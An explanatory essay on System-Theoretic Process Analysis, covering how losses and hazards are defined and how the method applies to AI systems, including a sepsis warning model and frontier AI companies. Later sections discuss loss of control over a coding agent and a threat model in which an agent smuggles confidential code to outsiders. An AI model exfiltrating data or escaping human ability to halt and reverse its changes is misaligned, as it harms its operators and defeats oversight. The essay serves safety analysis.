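# Losses before hazards in STPA, and how the step is applied to AI systems

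## What STPA means by a loss and a hazard, and why losses come first

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which means working out in advance how a system could cause serious damage. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it with her colleague John Thomas, and it is used mainly in aviation, defence and the car industry. Analysts first list losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system refuse to accept. They then list hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. Many older methods start instead with the parts of a machine and the ways each part might break.

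This order rests on a theory of why accidents happen that Leveson calls STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when nothing enforces a safety constraint, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or a maximum pressure in a well. "Control" here includes interlocks, maintenance procedures, regulators and even insurance. Safety engineers have traditionally seen an accident as a chain of failures, each causing the next, and tried to prevent it by making parts more reliable or putting barriers between the failures. Broken parts still matter in STAMP, but as one of several reasons a constraint may not hold.

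Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the handbook that most practitioners work from, divide STPA into four steps. Air traffic control gives a running example:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis. Stakeholders name the losses (people die in a collision). The analysts decide what counts as the system, write the hazards (aircraft violate minimum separation) and invert each hazard to get a system-level constraint (aircraft must keep minimum separation).
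2. Model the control structure, meaning who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. Controllers instruct pilots, pilots steer aircraft, and radar and radio carry reports the other way.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. These are commands that lead to a hazard in some context because a controller gives them, withholds them, mistimes them or applies them for the wrong duration. A ground controller who does not issue an instruction needed to keep two aircraft apart is one case.
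4. Find the loss scenarios, the causes that could lie behind an unsafe control action or a hazard. Perhaps the ground controller's picture of where the aircraft are is out of date.

Analysts carry out the second and third steps the same way whether they care about safety, security or privacy. People's values enter the analysis in the first step, and the later steps refer back to it. A command is unsafe because it leads to a listed hazard, and the hazard is listed because it leads to a listed loss. Analysts record these links, a practice called traceability, and can then rank their findings by the losses at stake. If nobody lists the leak of private data as a loss, analysts won't identify a command as unsafe when its only bad effect is to leak private data.

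### The definitions

For Leveson and Thomas, a loss involves something of value to stakeholders, who are anyone with a stake in the system, such as users, operators, customers and producers. Losses include death, injury, damaged property, pollution, a failed mission, a ruined reputation, leaked information and anything else that stakeholders find unacceptable. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) shows how broad this definition is with an example from the design of a probe to an icy moon. One of the listed losses is that a later mission mistakes microbes from Earth for native life. Nobody would die and no equipment would break, but the scientists who paid for the mission would lose what they wanted from it.

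A system is a set of components that act together towards a common goal. It is an abstraction, and the analyst decides what belongs to it. The system boundary is the line around the chosen components, and everything outside it is the environment.

In STPA, a hazard is "a system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions.

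A hazard has to be a state of the system. An aircraft flying too close to a mountain is a hazard in this sense, but the mountain itself is not, though pilots often call it one. A leaking hydraulic line is not a hazard either, because it is a possible cause of a hazard inside one component. Leveson accepts hazards written as either conditions or events, as long as analysts use one form consistently. For example, they could write "chemicals from the plant are in the air" as a condition or "chemicals escape from the plant" as an event.

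Because the definition assumes worst-case conditions, a state can be a hazard even when no loss follows. If a plant releases toxic gas and the wind carries it out to sea, nobody is harmed, but the release is still a hazard because with a different wind the gas would have reached a town. Two aircraft that come too close are also in a hazardous state, even if the pilots see each other in time to avoid a collision, because in fog or with a distracted crew they might not. At this stage, analysts do not consider how often such conditions occur.

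A hazard "will lead to a loss" only under worst-case environmental conditions, so it may occur many times without causing one. A state that could not lead to a loss in any environment is not a hazard and needs no analysis.

### Why losses and hazards are separate lists

STPA lists losses and hazards separately mainly because engineers can control hazards but may not control the other conditions that lead to a loss. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant. Whether people die after an accident there may depend on how much radioactive material is released, whether a city is nearby and which way the wind blows. The plant's engineers have some control over the release, but none over the wind and possibly none over the city. So loss of life is listed as a loss, the release of radioactive material is listed as a hazard, and the wind and the city are treated as part of the worst-case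 environment. Leveson writes this relationship as a formula: hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ accident (loss).

The boundary should therefore enclose the parts over which designers or operators have some control, and moving it changes the hazards. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that a company builds far from any town, but that people later settle around because land is cheap or the jobs are close. The plant's designer cannot stop them, but a local authority can through zoning, so an analysis of the plant and the authority together would include extra hazards, such as homes within reach of a release. Narrowing the boundary also changes the hazards. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Tutorial*, uses the example of collision-avoidance equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend. If the loss is a collision, the hazard for the aircraft is a near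 miss, while the hazard for the equipment is that it causes a near miss or does not prevent one.

A developer can abuse this freedom by drawing the boundary tightly and declaring every awkward factor part of the environment. Leveson calls the choice of boundary arbitrary but important, and she advises studying the larger system, including people and institutions, before dividing the work among the designers of its parts. The list of losses also gives some protection, because it stays the same when the boundary is narrowed. Residents' deaths remain on the list even when the plant's engineers have no control over where the residents live, so a reviewer can ask who is dealing with the part of the problem that the engineers have placed outside the boundary.

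Losses are also written first because they set the goals of the analysis. According to Leveson's chapter in *An STPA Primer* (2013), that decision belongs to whoever is responsible for allocating resources, which may be a government, an industry body or a company. Engineers who started with hazards would be choosing the goals themselves, based on what they knew how to control.

### Accidents in which nothing failed

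The second reason is that an analyst who starts from broken parts can miss accidents in which no part breaks. The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, was to slow its descent with engines that its software would shut off when sensors on the landing legs signalled touchdown. The sensors normally gave false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent, but nobody had included this behaviour in the software's requirements. The software was not supposed to be running yet, but its engineers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. It registered a touchdown and shut the engines off about 40 metres above the surface.

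The legs worked and the software met its specification. In engineering, a component fails when it cannot perform its intended function, and no component here failed in that sense. Even a thorough list of the ways each part could fail would therefore have omitted this accident. Leveson calls it a component interaction accident, as distinct from a component failure accident.

An analyst who starts from the loss, here the loss of the mission, might write the hazard as "the lander loses its controlled descent before reaching the surface", which mentions no part and no failure. In the third step, the analyst then has to ask when a command to cut the engines would produce that state, and the answer is any time before touchdown. In the fourth, the analyst asks how the software could issue the command early, and a false touchdown signal is among the first things to check. This looks easier in hindsight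 than it would have been in the 1990s, and the example shows only that an analyst can find the problem this way. It is not an argument against looking for failures, either. Leveson (2004) grants that chain-of-events models work well for losses caused by physical components breaking.

### From "accident" to "loss"

The definition of a hazard has changed over thirty years, which affects how to read older analyses. In *Safeware* (1995), Leveson's first book on the subject, the central word was "accident", an undesired and unplanned event that results in at least a specified level of loss. A hazard was a system state that would "inevitably" lead to an accident if certain conditions also held outside the system. She mentioned the worst case only when explaining how to grade a hazard's severity.

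By 2011 the definition of a hazard included the worst case and no longer used the word "inevitably". An accident was now "undesired or unplanned", with "or" replacing "and". In 2013 Thomas used the heading "Accident (Loss)" in his slides, and the 2018 handbook used only "loss", to avoid confusion between industries that speak of accidents, mishaps or adverse events. The new term also doesn't imply that the event was unplanned, so it easily covers data theft, which an attacker plans.

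The most recent wording is looser because it replaces "will" with "can". In April 2026, Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* described a hazardous state as one "for which there are conditions under which a loss can occur". The phrase appears in passing in an overview for process engineers, which refers readers to the 2018 handbook for STPA itself, so the handbook's definition remains the one to work from. But the new wording is close to one that Leveson rejected in 2011.

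### Rival definitions

She rejected the idea of a hazard as anything that has the potential to do harm or can lead to an accident. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which international standards committees follow when they write about safety, similarly defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Revision C of MIL-STD-882, the American military's system safety standard, defined a hazard as a condition that is prerequisite to a mishap, and the later revision E defines it as a real or potential condition that could lead to one.

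Suppose an airliner crossing a mountain range drifts off course and hits a peak. Under the Guide 51 wording, the mountain is a hazard because it is a potential source of harm. Under revision C, the aircraft's presence in the air over the range is a hazard because the crash could not happen without it. Under the STPA definition, the hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to terrain. The two broader wordings would also cover this state, but Leveson objects that they cover too much else, including conditions that no designer can remove. For example, an air traffic system that kept all aircraft out of the airspace would have no collisions, but it would be useless.

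How much this matters in practice is less certain. In her chapter of the *Primer*, Leveson suspects that analysts who use the broader wordings end up with lists that meet her narrower one, because otherwise they could never finish a list. The difference will be clearest when someone borrows a list of "hazards" from another standard and finds that it mixes mountains, causes and normal operating states.

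### Ladkin's criticism

In 1998 the computer scientist Peter Ladkin published a careful critique of the definitions in Leveson's *Safeware*. He built a toy world of three objects, x, y and z, each with the value 1, 2 or 3. At each step, one object's value rises by 1, and every available move is equally likely. The system consists of x and y, which both start at 1. The environment is z, which starts at 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The system reaches its goal if y gets to 3 while x is still at 1. The loss occurs if the world reaches x = 1, y = 2, z = 3.

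On the *Safeware* definition, x = 1 and y = 2 is a hazard, because a loss follows if the environment variable z rises to 3. The starting state, with x and y both at 1, is not a hazard, because no change in z can cause a loss until the system itself changes. But if z is already at 3 when y goes from 1 to 2, the loss occurs at that step, with no hazard state before it. Ladkin calculated the total probability of loss as 49/162, or about 30 per cent, of which 39/162 comes from losses with no preceding hazard. He concluded that any definition of risk through hazard alone is "seriously misleading".

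Ladkin's second complaint was about arithmetic. *Safeware* defined risk by combining the likelihood of the hazard with the likelihood that the hazard leads to an accident. In the toy world, the system enters the hazard state with probability 7/27, and it enters that state and then has a loss with probability 5/81. If the two likelihoods are multiplied, the second must be 5/21. Ladkin dismissed this figure because every probability in his model has a denominator whose only prime factors are 2 and 3. He was mistaken. Of the runs that enter the hazard, 3/7 do so with z at 1, where the chance of loss is 1/9, and 4/7 with z at 2, where it is 1/3. The probability that the hazard leads to a loss is therefore 3/7 × 1/9 + 4/7 × 1/3 = 5/21. The denominator has a factor of 7 because the calculation covers only runs that reach the hazard, as it should when the question is what a hazard leads to.

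The skipped hazard is a real difficulty, and the best reply is that STPA uses hazards to derive constraints and, as the *Primer* makes plain, yields no probability figure. When the loss occurs by the short route, the system is at x = 1, y = 2 at that moment. Ladkin does not count this as passing through the hazard, because the accident has already happened by then. That order matters for adding up probabilities but not for writing constraints. The system is in that state whenever a loss occurs in the toy world, so a system that never entered it would never suffer the loss. In Leveson's 2026 paper, risk depends on how well the controls enforce the constraints.

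Under this reply, the constraint forbids the mission, because y cannot reach 3 without passing through 2. That seems right for a machine that ends in disaster three times in ten. Its designer needs to find another route to the goal or widen the system boundary to gain some control over z.

Ladkin did not think the alternatives were better. He tried a definition that replaced inevitability with a threshold of likelihood, found that it had the same problem, and judged Leveson's version an appropriate refinement of the definitions in the literature and the standards. His later glossary, *Definitions and Terminology*, raises a different problem for definitions that rely on a worst case. A strong enough storm will destroy an airliner on a routine flight, so routine flight would count as a hazard. Leveson and Thomas exclude such cases with a separate rule that a hazard must be a state to prevent,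 never one that the system needs to be in to do its job. The analyst therefore has to know what the system is for before applying the definition, which does not distinguish hazards from normal operation on its own.

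## Choosing the losses for an AI system

Leveson and Thomas give a short procedure for listing losses. The analyst names the stakeholders, asks what each of them values in the system or wants from it, and turns each answer into a loss. For an airline that wants a fleet of usable aircraft, the loss is "loss of aircraft", and for a city that depends on a power station, it is "loss of power generation". The stakeholders should agree on the list before any analysis begins, though management, a regulator or a customer may also supply it.

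A loss should not mention a component or a cause, which rules out "brake failure" and "human error". For an AI system, the same rule excludes "biased training data" and "the model invents a diagnosis". Both are possible causes of harm to a patient, and an analyst who lists them as losses has assumed a cause before doing the analysis. Analysts should also write down any loss they have decided to leave out, so that a reviewer knows the omission was deliberate. Ranking the losses is optional, but it lets analysts rank their later findings in the same order.

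### The losses in three AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three systems that differ in how they work and how much they leave to people. A Dutch team was designing the first, a linear regression model to warn clinicians that a preterm infant may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinician still makes the decision. A Canadian team was developing the second, software that learns by trial and error how much insulin a diabetic patient needs. An artificial pancreas would then deliver the dose with no human in the loop. The third was a general text-to-image generator, which artists use to sketch storyboards for videos.

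| System | Safety-critical losses | Performance-related losses | Sociotechnical losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Death or injury of the infants | Time; the physician's reputation | Patient privacy |
| Insulin dosing | Death or injury of the patient | Efficiency; money | Quality of life (comfort and autonomy) |
| Storyboarding | None | Efficiency; quality; reputation | Creativity; diversity; accessibility |

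Safety-critical losses are the traditional ones: death, injury, and damage to property or the environment. Performance-related losses arise when the system works less well than people expected, or when someone loses money or reputation. Sociotechnical losses are harms to individuals and groups that fit neither description. Only two of the fourteen losses are safety-critical, and an analyst who considered only that class would have found no losses for the storyboarding tool.

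Rismani and colleagues' conclusion that the first step of STPA needs "a substantive reinterpretation" for AI seems a little strong. Leveson and Thomas's own sample list already includes lost customer satisfaction and leaked information, and their unaltered procedure would have produced most of the table. The bigger change is in where analysts look for losses, for which Rismani and colleagues recommend published taxonomies of algorithmic harm, the relevant industry's regulations, and research with the affected communities.

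They also define a loss more loosely, as occurring when a stakeholder's value is "disregarded or violated", whereas Leveson and Thomas require that the stakeholder find the outcome unacceptable. Clinicians value their time, so lost time qualifies under the looser definition. It qualifies under the stricter one only if a stakeholder finds it unacceptable, a condition that an analyst can use to shorten a long list of losses.

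### Contested losses

The death of an infant is clearly a loss, but "loss of diversity" is open to interpretation. It could mean that the generated images show too narrow a range of people, that storyboards by different artists start to look alike, or that fewer kinds of artist find work. An analyst has to know which meaning is intended before deciding whether a system state leads to that loss. Even people who agree on the meaning may disagree about whether it is a loss, since a studio with a strict house style may want its storyboards to look alike.

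Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have mostly used STPA where people already agree on what is unsafe, while the harms of AI are contested and depend on context. They argue that listing losses brings the disagreement out early and in the open. The procedure doesn't guarantee that an analyst will be thorough, but anyone who reads the list can see what is missing and object, which only helps if somebody outside the team gets to read it.

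Because an analyst's values affect the outcome, one suggestion is to use several analysts, chosen to differ from each other, and compare their results. This should catch losses that one person forgot, but it won't settle whether something is a loss at all, which is for the stakeholders to decide.

The gain in coverage is still real, as the storyboarding tool shows. Such tools have safety filters, classifiers that block forbidden prompts and images. A filter that is too lax lets harmful images through, and one that is too strict blocks legitimate work. If reputation were the only loss on the list, an analyst would probably look for ways the filter could be too lax. When creativity and accessibility are also listed, an overly strict filter leads to a loss too, and the developers have to decide how much of one kind of loss to accept to avoid the other.

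A contested loss is worth listing as long as the analyst writes down who holds the value and what would count as losing it. For example, two people can check whether storyboards show women only in domestic roles, even if they rank that loss differently. If the stakeholders still disagree, the analyst can keep the entry and record the disagreement beside it.

### Whose losses count

The choice of stakeholders largely determines the losses. For the sepsis system, Rismani's main sources were a published article and a preliminary meeting with the developer and a data scientist. For the insulin system, she met two researchers every month for eight months. Both medical lists include patients' losses, but she learned of them through experts and documents. The storyboarding case drew on eight interviews and a workshop with fifteen participants, and artists who use the tools took part. But its list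 has no loss for members of the public harmed by false images, so Rismani and colleagues could trace the spread of false or harmful content only to losses of quality and reputation.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, narrowed the stakeholders on purpose. They analysed a generic company at the frontier of AI development that lets an AI agent write and change its internal code. They reconstructed the company from public documents, drew the system boundary around it, and took its developers and executives as the stakeholders. Their six losses are:

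- L-1: intellectual property or proprietary information
- L-2: integrity regarding the company's ethical standards or safety policies
- L-3: reputation
- L-4: revenue or shareholder value
- L-5: regulatory compliance or legal standing
- L-6: human agency or control over internal infrastructure or the codebase

Carlucci and colleagues assign loss of life to society rather than to the company, along with loss of human control over critical infrastructure or the whole planet. They treat society as a higher-level stakeholder affected by what the company produces. The same event can cause different losses at the two levels. If someone steals a model, the company loses property, while society may face the uncontrolled spread of a dangerous technology. Carlucci and colleagues argue that mixing the levels would blur the system boundary and make the analysis too diffuse to produce actionable requirements.

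This is a good reason to keep the boundary narrow, but a weaker reason to shorten the list of losses. STPA requires hazards, but not losses, to lie within the boundary. The nuclear plant's engineers can list deaths in a nearby city as a loss and still keep the analysis manageable, because the hazards they analyze concern only the plant.

The omission may not change which states count as hazards. Carlucci and colleagues trace all eight of their hazards to loss of reputation, and a company whose AI killed people would, in the worst case, lose its reputation too. The omission has a bigger effect on what the company does after a hazard has occurred, because analysts also use STPA to derive constraints for limiting the resulting loss. A company can limit damage to its reputation by keeping quiet, even when limiting deaths would require warning people.

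Leaving deaths off the list of losses also makes findings harder to rank, because a flaw that could kill thousands and a flaw that could embarrass the company may trace to the same losses. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their findings because estimating severity and likelihood would need operating data that companies don't publish. But stakeholders can rank losses without such data, since they only have to say which outcomes they would least accept.

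The exclusion is at least explicit, as Leveson and Thomas require, and it is not unusual. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) also lists six losses that all belong to an AI company, including lost research productivity and legal violations. It notes that a full analysis might add compromised national security as a loss for another stakeholder. By contrast, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) allows for losses as large as human extinction, economic collapse and authoritarian control.

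A developer can reasonably leave society's losses to a separate analysis if somebody carries that analysis out and includes regulators and other companies within its system boundary. Until then, the developer's list of losses should include loss of life, with a note of who else has some control over whether people die.

### Is loss of control a loss or a hazard?

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns loss of control, meaning roughly that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Barrett and colleagues report two views on whether to count it as a loss in STPA. Francesca Gomez, in a 2025 essay they cite, treats it as a harm in itself, alongside financial loss and loss of life. On this view, losing control of an AI does psychological harm, and people should prevent it whether or not other harm follows. The more common view is that loss of control leads to a hazardous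 state, which may then result in harm. For example, someone whose well-being depends on a system that nobody controls any more is in danger but has not yet been hurt.

STAMP adds to the confusion because it treats every accident as involving a loss of control in the broad sense, even one caused by a jammed valve. Barrett and colleagues mostly use "loss of control" this way, for the causes that take a system outside its safety constraints. An analyst therefore has to say what people have lost control of before listing "loss of control" as either a loss or a hazard.

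Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control much more tightly. For their coding agent, it is a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm to the company or society. This definition has almost exactly the form of a hazard, because it describes a state of the system and the harm that may follow. Yet they also include control over the codebase in their list of losses, as L-6.

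The classification changes what the analyst does next. If loss of control is a hazard, the analyst inverts it to get a constraint, such as that engineers must always be able to halt the agent and undo its changes before they cause serious harm. A second constraint is that the company must detect any loss of control and regain it. The analyst must also trace the hazard to at least one loss, so its importance depends on which losses are on the list. If the only loss listed were stolen code, loss of control would matter only because it could lead to theft.

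If loss of control is classed as a loss, it needs no further consequence to justify it. The hazards are then the states that lead to it, such as an agent having more permissions than its task requires, and the constraints apply to those earlier states. The stakeholders also have to rank loss of control directly against death or bankruptcy.

Whether analysts count losing control of an AI as a loss or as a hazard, they will flag many of the same situations. For example, a company might hand more and more decisions to an AI and be pleased with the results. The company has already suffered a loss if control is valuable in itself. Even if it isn't, the situation is a hazard, because in the worst case the AI will do something disastrous that nobody can stop.

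Severity is harder to handle. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, grades loss of control by how many people it affects, how badly it affects them, and how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. Its mildest grade, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but fall short of what American agencies treat as a national-level event. The number of people harmed describes the losses that follow, so this part of the scale suits an analyst who treats loss of control as a hazard. The difficulty of interrupting the harm affects whether the company can meet the second constraint. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, describes a scenario with "no clear path to regaining control". A constraint to regain control would be of little use in that scenario, and the analyst might as well treat the state as a loss and focus on preventing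 it.

By the definition of a loss, losing control counts as a loss if some stakeholder values control for its own sake, as citizens may value governing themselves, and as a hazard if people want control only because it protects something else. L-6 can count as a loss, since a company may well regard control of its own codebase as something it owns.

Listing loss of control as both a loss and a hazard causes trouble because the hazard can repeat the loss. Carlucci and colleagues come close to this with a hazard, traced to L-6, in which the company cannot safely roll back or shut down the agent. They already count being unable to reverse or halt the agent's changes as part of loss of control. An analyst who keeps L-6 could avoid the repetition by writing the hazard as an earlier state, such as the agent running on servers that the company has no tested way to switch off.

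### Starting from losses or from threats

In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) proposed STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security that begins with losses. Security specialists often begin with threats instead, asking who might attack, how, and through which weakness. Young and Leveson observe that security and safety engineers both work to prevent losses. In their account, a threat exploits a vulnerable state that the system has already entered, so the analysis should look for what in the system's structure allowed that state. A team of security, operations and domain experts works from the losses down to the vulnerable states, which serve as the hazards.

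This approach is attractive because defenders have little control over who attacks them but a good deal over their own system. A company may never finish listing the people who might steal its code, but "source code leaves the company without authorisation" covers a foreign spy, a careless employee and an AI agent. That is a reason to start with the system, but it isn't evidence that analysts who do so find more problems. Young and Leveson said only that the approach "may be suitable" for securing complex systems. Analysts still have to consider threats when working out how the vulnerable state could arise, because a spy and a careless employee call for different defences.

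Mylius argues that where threat modelling has already identified hazards of particular concern, safety work should try to prevent those before it aims for full coverage. Mylius's example is an AI agent that runs experiments on a company's confidential code and may try to smuggle the code out. Mylius lists losses, but then takes the hazards from an existing threat model, which had produced eighteen, and concentrates on one, the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders. AI companies' safety policies already work in a similar way. They list a few dangerous capabilities, based on plausible threats that could do very great damage, and commit the company to protective measures if a model reaches them.

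Analysts can pick one loss and follow up only the unsafe control actions that could lead to it, which answers the complaint that STPA takes too long for a fast-moving company. They still need a detailed model of the whole control structure, so they save time only in the later steps.

The hazards can be no more complete than the threat model behind them. Mylius notes that AI companies describe finding hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, and criticises them for lacking a systematic method. STPA can then find many causes of the listed hazards, including organisational ones that the experts never considered, but an analyst has no reason to look for causes of a hazard that nobody listed. Mylius prints four of the eighteen hazards. None of the four traces to lost research productivity, though that is on the list of losses, and a threat model of theft would not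 be expected to produce one that did.

Writing the losses first takes little work and exposes this kind of gap. The analyst can take hazards from a threat model, trace each one to a loss, and check for losses that no hazard leads to. The company may still decide to focus almost entirely on theft, but it will know which losses it has set aside.

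## Writing the hazards and testing them

Once the stakeholders have agreed on the losses, analysts write the hazards. Leveson and Thomas divide a hazard statement into three parts: the system, the unsafe condition, and a link to the losses that may follow. In "aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight [L1, L2]", the aircraft are the system, the violation is the condition, and the bracketed labels refer to loss of life and damage to the aircraft. The wording can vary as long as all three parts are included.

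Each candidate then has to meet three criteria:

1. It is a state or condition of the system, so it is neither a state of the environment nor a cause inside one component.
2. It will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment.
3. It is a state to prevent.

"Aircraft in flight" arguably meets the first two but fails the third, because aircraft have to fly to be of any use.

### Hazards for a hospital ward

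A ward for premature infants might use a sepsis warning model much like the one Rismani and colleagues studied. Staff need warnings because the symptoms of sepsis resemble those of other conditions in newborns, and laboratory tests reveal little until the disease is well advanced. The losses in this example include the death or injury of an infant (L-1) and the loss of patient privacy (L-2).

The system boundary goes around the ward, its staff and the model, because the hospital has some control over all three. It can replace the model, change the rota or rewrite the procedure for answering alarms. It has little control over how fast an infection spreads or how strong an infant is, so those belong to the environment.

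"The model misses a case", probably the first hazard to come to mind, fails the first criterion because it is a component-level cause. If the model misses a case, a nurse may still notice that the infant is ill, and an infant may go untreated even when the model does raise an alarm. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming a component at this stage restricts the analysis and makes other causes easy to overlook. An analyst who starts from missed cases will study the model's accuracy and may never ask who answers alarms at night.

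A better candidate describes the ward:

- H-1: The ward leaves an infant with sepsis untreated beyond the time limit [L-1].

H-1 is a state of the whole ward, whatever the cause. In the worst case, a very weak infant has a fast infection and dies. The ward never needs to be in this state to do its work. H-1 therefore meets all three criteria. The closest hazard in Rismani and colleagues' own analysis is that the physician diagnoses sepsis too late, whereas H-1 also covers a prompt diagnosis followed by a slow delivery from the pharmacy.

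Clinicians have to set the time limit and decide when the clock starts. If it started with the alarm, an infant the model never flagged could not exceed the limit. The clock should start with the infant's condition, perhaps at the first signs in the medical record, even if staff recognise them as sepsis only later.

With H-1 alone, the ward could avoid every hazard on its list by giving antibiotics to all the infants all the time. Early antibiotics have harmful side effects, so the list needs a hazard for overtreatment too. "The ward gives antibiotics to an infant without sepsis" fails for the same reason as "aircraft in flight", because clinicians often have to start treatment on suspicion, before they can be sure. A narrower version passes:

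- H-2: The ward gives antibiotics to an infant with no grounds for suspecting infection [L-1].

The hospital now has to say whether an alarm from the model is enough to count as grounds.

### Common mistakes

Analysts who learned older methods often list failures as hazards, such as "the alarm system breaks down". Leveson and Thomas's counterexample is controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies an aircraft into the ground while still in control of it. A list of purely technical failures may omit this. Similarly, no equipment has failed on the ward if the model raises a correct alarm while the only nurse is busy with another infant. If the hospital ordered a model that flags nine in ten infants with sepsis, missing the tenth is not a failure either, because the model still meets its specification. In her 2026 paper, Leveson traces most losses involving software to flawed requirements,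 including the loss of the Mars Polar Lander.

Another mistake is to use the word "unsafe" in a hazard, as in "the ward provides unsafe care". This is circular, because the hazards define what "unsafe" means for the system. Leveson and Thomas report that analysts who wrote such hazards struggled with the later steps and missed important cases. Leveson comes close to the same mistake in *Engineering a Safer World*, where she gives the hazard for a NASA management structure as "poor engineering and management decision making leading to a loss". A reviewer cannot tell from this which decisions are poor. The useful detail is in the requirements she derives from it, for example that technical decisions about safety must be independent of cost and schedule. In an analysis of an AI system, "harmful output" and "misaligned behaviour" would be just as vague.

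Leveson and Thomas also advise against using "unintended" and "accidental" in a hazard. An infant with untreated sepsis is in the same danger whether or not anybody meant it, so these words add nothing to the description of the condition and may exclude deliberate acts.

A list can also be too long. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards once there are more than about seven to ten, and Rismani and colleagues suggest starting with two to six. Reviewers find it hard to see what is missing from a long list, and the extra entries are often causes of hazards already listed. "Night staff overlook an alarm", "the pager is out of range" and "the pharmacy is slow" are all causes of H-1, and analysts will look for causes in the later steps.

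If a team needs more detail, it can split a hazard into sub-hazards by asking what the system has to control to prevent the hazard. For an aircraft that comes too close to objects on the ground, Leveson and Thomas list deceleration, acceleration and steering, and derive ten sub-hazards from them. For H-1, the ward has to control how staff recognise sepsis, decide on treatment and deliver it.

According to Leveson, no tool exists for finding hazards, and no set of hazards is right or wrong. The stakeholders agree on which ones are important to avoid. She says that finding hazards is usually not difficult and that analysts make most of their mistakes later in the analysis. That is plausible for aviation or nuclear power, where a team can often reuse a list from an earlier project with small changes. Teams that analyse AI systems have fewer lists to reuse, so they should expect to revise their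 hazards as later steps reveal new ones.

### Turning hazards into constraints

The analyst inverts the hazard to get a system-level constraint. The constraint has a similar form to the hazard and consists of the system, the condition to enforce, and a link to the hazard.

- SC-1: The ward must treat every infant with sepsis within the time limit [H-1].

The ward will sometimes break this constraint, so the analyst adds another for when it does. Leveson and Thomas's version for aviation is that if aircraft violate minimum separation, someone or something must detect the violation and act to prevent a collision. For the ward:

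- SC-2: If an infant with sepsis goes untreated beyond the time limit, the ward must detect this and act to prevent death or lasting injury [H-1].

Unlike SC-1, SC-2 requires the ward to have another way to find the infant if the model never raised an alarm or staff dismissed it. Repeating the same alarm may not be enough.

Neither constraint specifies a solution. "A second nurse must check every alarm" would commit the hospital to one remedy before it has looked at others, such as cutting the number of false alarms. The Eclipse Foundation's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, written for software projects, similarly advises that a constraint should state what has to be true and leave open how to achieve it. The glossary treats system-level constraints as goals and leaves testable requirements for later steps.

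Constraints can conflict. Leveson's example is automatic train doors, which must open only when the train is standing at a platform, but must also let passengers out between stations in an emergency. Her constraints therefore allow the doors to open away from a platform in an emergency, once the train has stopped. On the ward, the constraint from H-2 is that staff must not give antibiotics without grounds for suspecting infection, while SC-1 gives them a reason to treat early. If the hospital counts an alarm alone as grounds, staff can treat sooner, but each false alarm may expose a healthy infant to the drugs. It is better for the hospital to debate this trade-off before the model is in use.

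### Counting the untreated infants

An invented example shows how far apart the rejected candidate and H-1 can be. Suppose 100 infants on the ward develop sepsis. The model flags 90 of them, and staff act in time on 63 of those flags (70 per cent). Staff also catch 5 of the 10 unflagged infants in time.

| | Infants with sepsis | Treated in time | Hazard H-1 occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the infant | 90 | 63 | 27 |
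| Model misses the infant | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 68 | 32 |

The hazard occurs for 32 infants, though the model missed only 10. In 27 of those 32 cases, the model was right but the ward did not treat the infant in time.

With these numbers, a perfect model would help very little. If it flagged all 100 infants and staff still acted on 70 per cent of the flags, 30 infants would go untreated instead of 32. If the hospital kept the existing model and got staff to act on 90 per cent of its flags, 81 flagged infants and 5 unflagged ones would get treatment in time, leaving 14 untreated.

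A more sensitive model could make matters worse. Lowering the alarm threshold usually helps a model catch more cases, but it also causes more false alarms, and staff who hear many false alarms start to ignore alarms. If the model flagged all 100 infants but staff acted on fewer than 68 per cent of the flags, more infants would go untreated than before.

STPA does not require estimates like these, and an analyst can discover that staff ignore alarms without knowing how often they do. If a hospital has such figures, it can use them to help decide what to fix first.

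A company that sells the model controls the model but not the ward, so it needs its own hazard. Leveson's hazard for an airliner's collision-avoidance equipment is that the equipment "causes or contributes to" a near miss. The company could similarly write "the model causes or contributes to an infant with sepsis going untreated beyond the time limit". This covers missed cases, late alarms, and false alarms that teach staff not to respond. One of Leveson's constraints for the collision-avoidance equipment is that unwanted alarms must be rare enough not to add to the cockpit workload, and the same constraint would suit the ward.

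### Can a capability be a hazard?

People who worry about advanced AI often point to what a model can do. One candidate hazard of this kind is "the model can write exploit code", meaning code that uses a flaw in other software to break into it. Leveson and Thomas wrote their criteria with aircraft and power stations in mind, so applying them to an AI capability is an inference.

Suppose a company sells the model to security testers, who break into their clients' systems, with permission, to find flaws before criminals do. The model's ability to write exploit code could lead to a loss in the worst case, but the testers are paying for that ability, and the model has it whenever it is doing its job. The candidate hazard therefore fails the third criterion, as "aircraft in flight" does. Inverting it would give the constraint that the model must not be able to write exploit code, and the model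 could then no longer do the work the company sells it for.

The hazard has to be a narrower state that the company never wants, such as "the service gives working exploit code to someone without permission to test the target". The company derives two constraints from this hazard. The service must give such code only to people with permission to test the target, and if anyone else receives it, the company must detect this and act to prevent or limit an attack.

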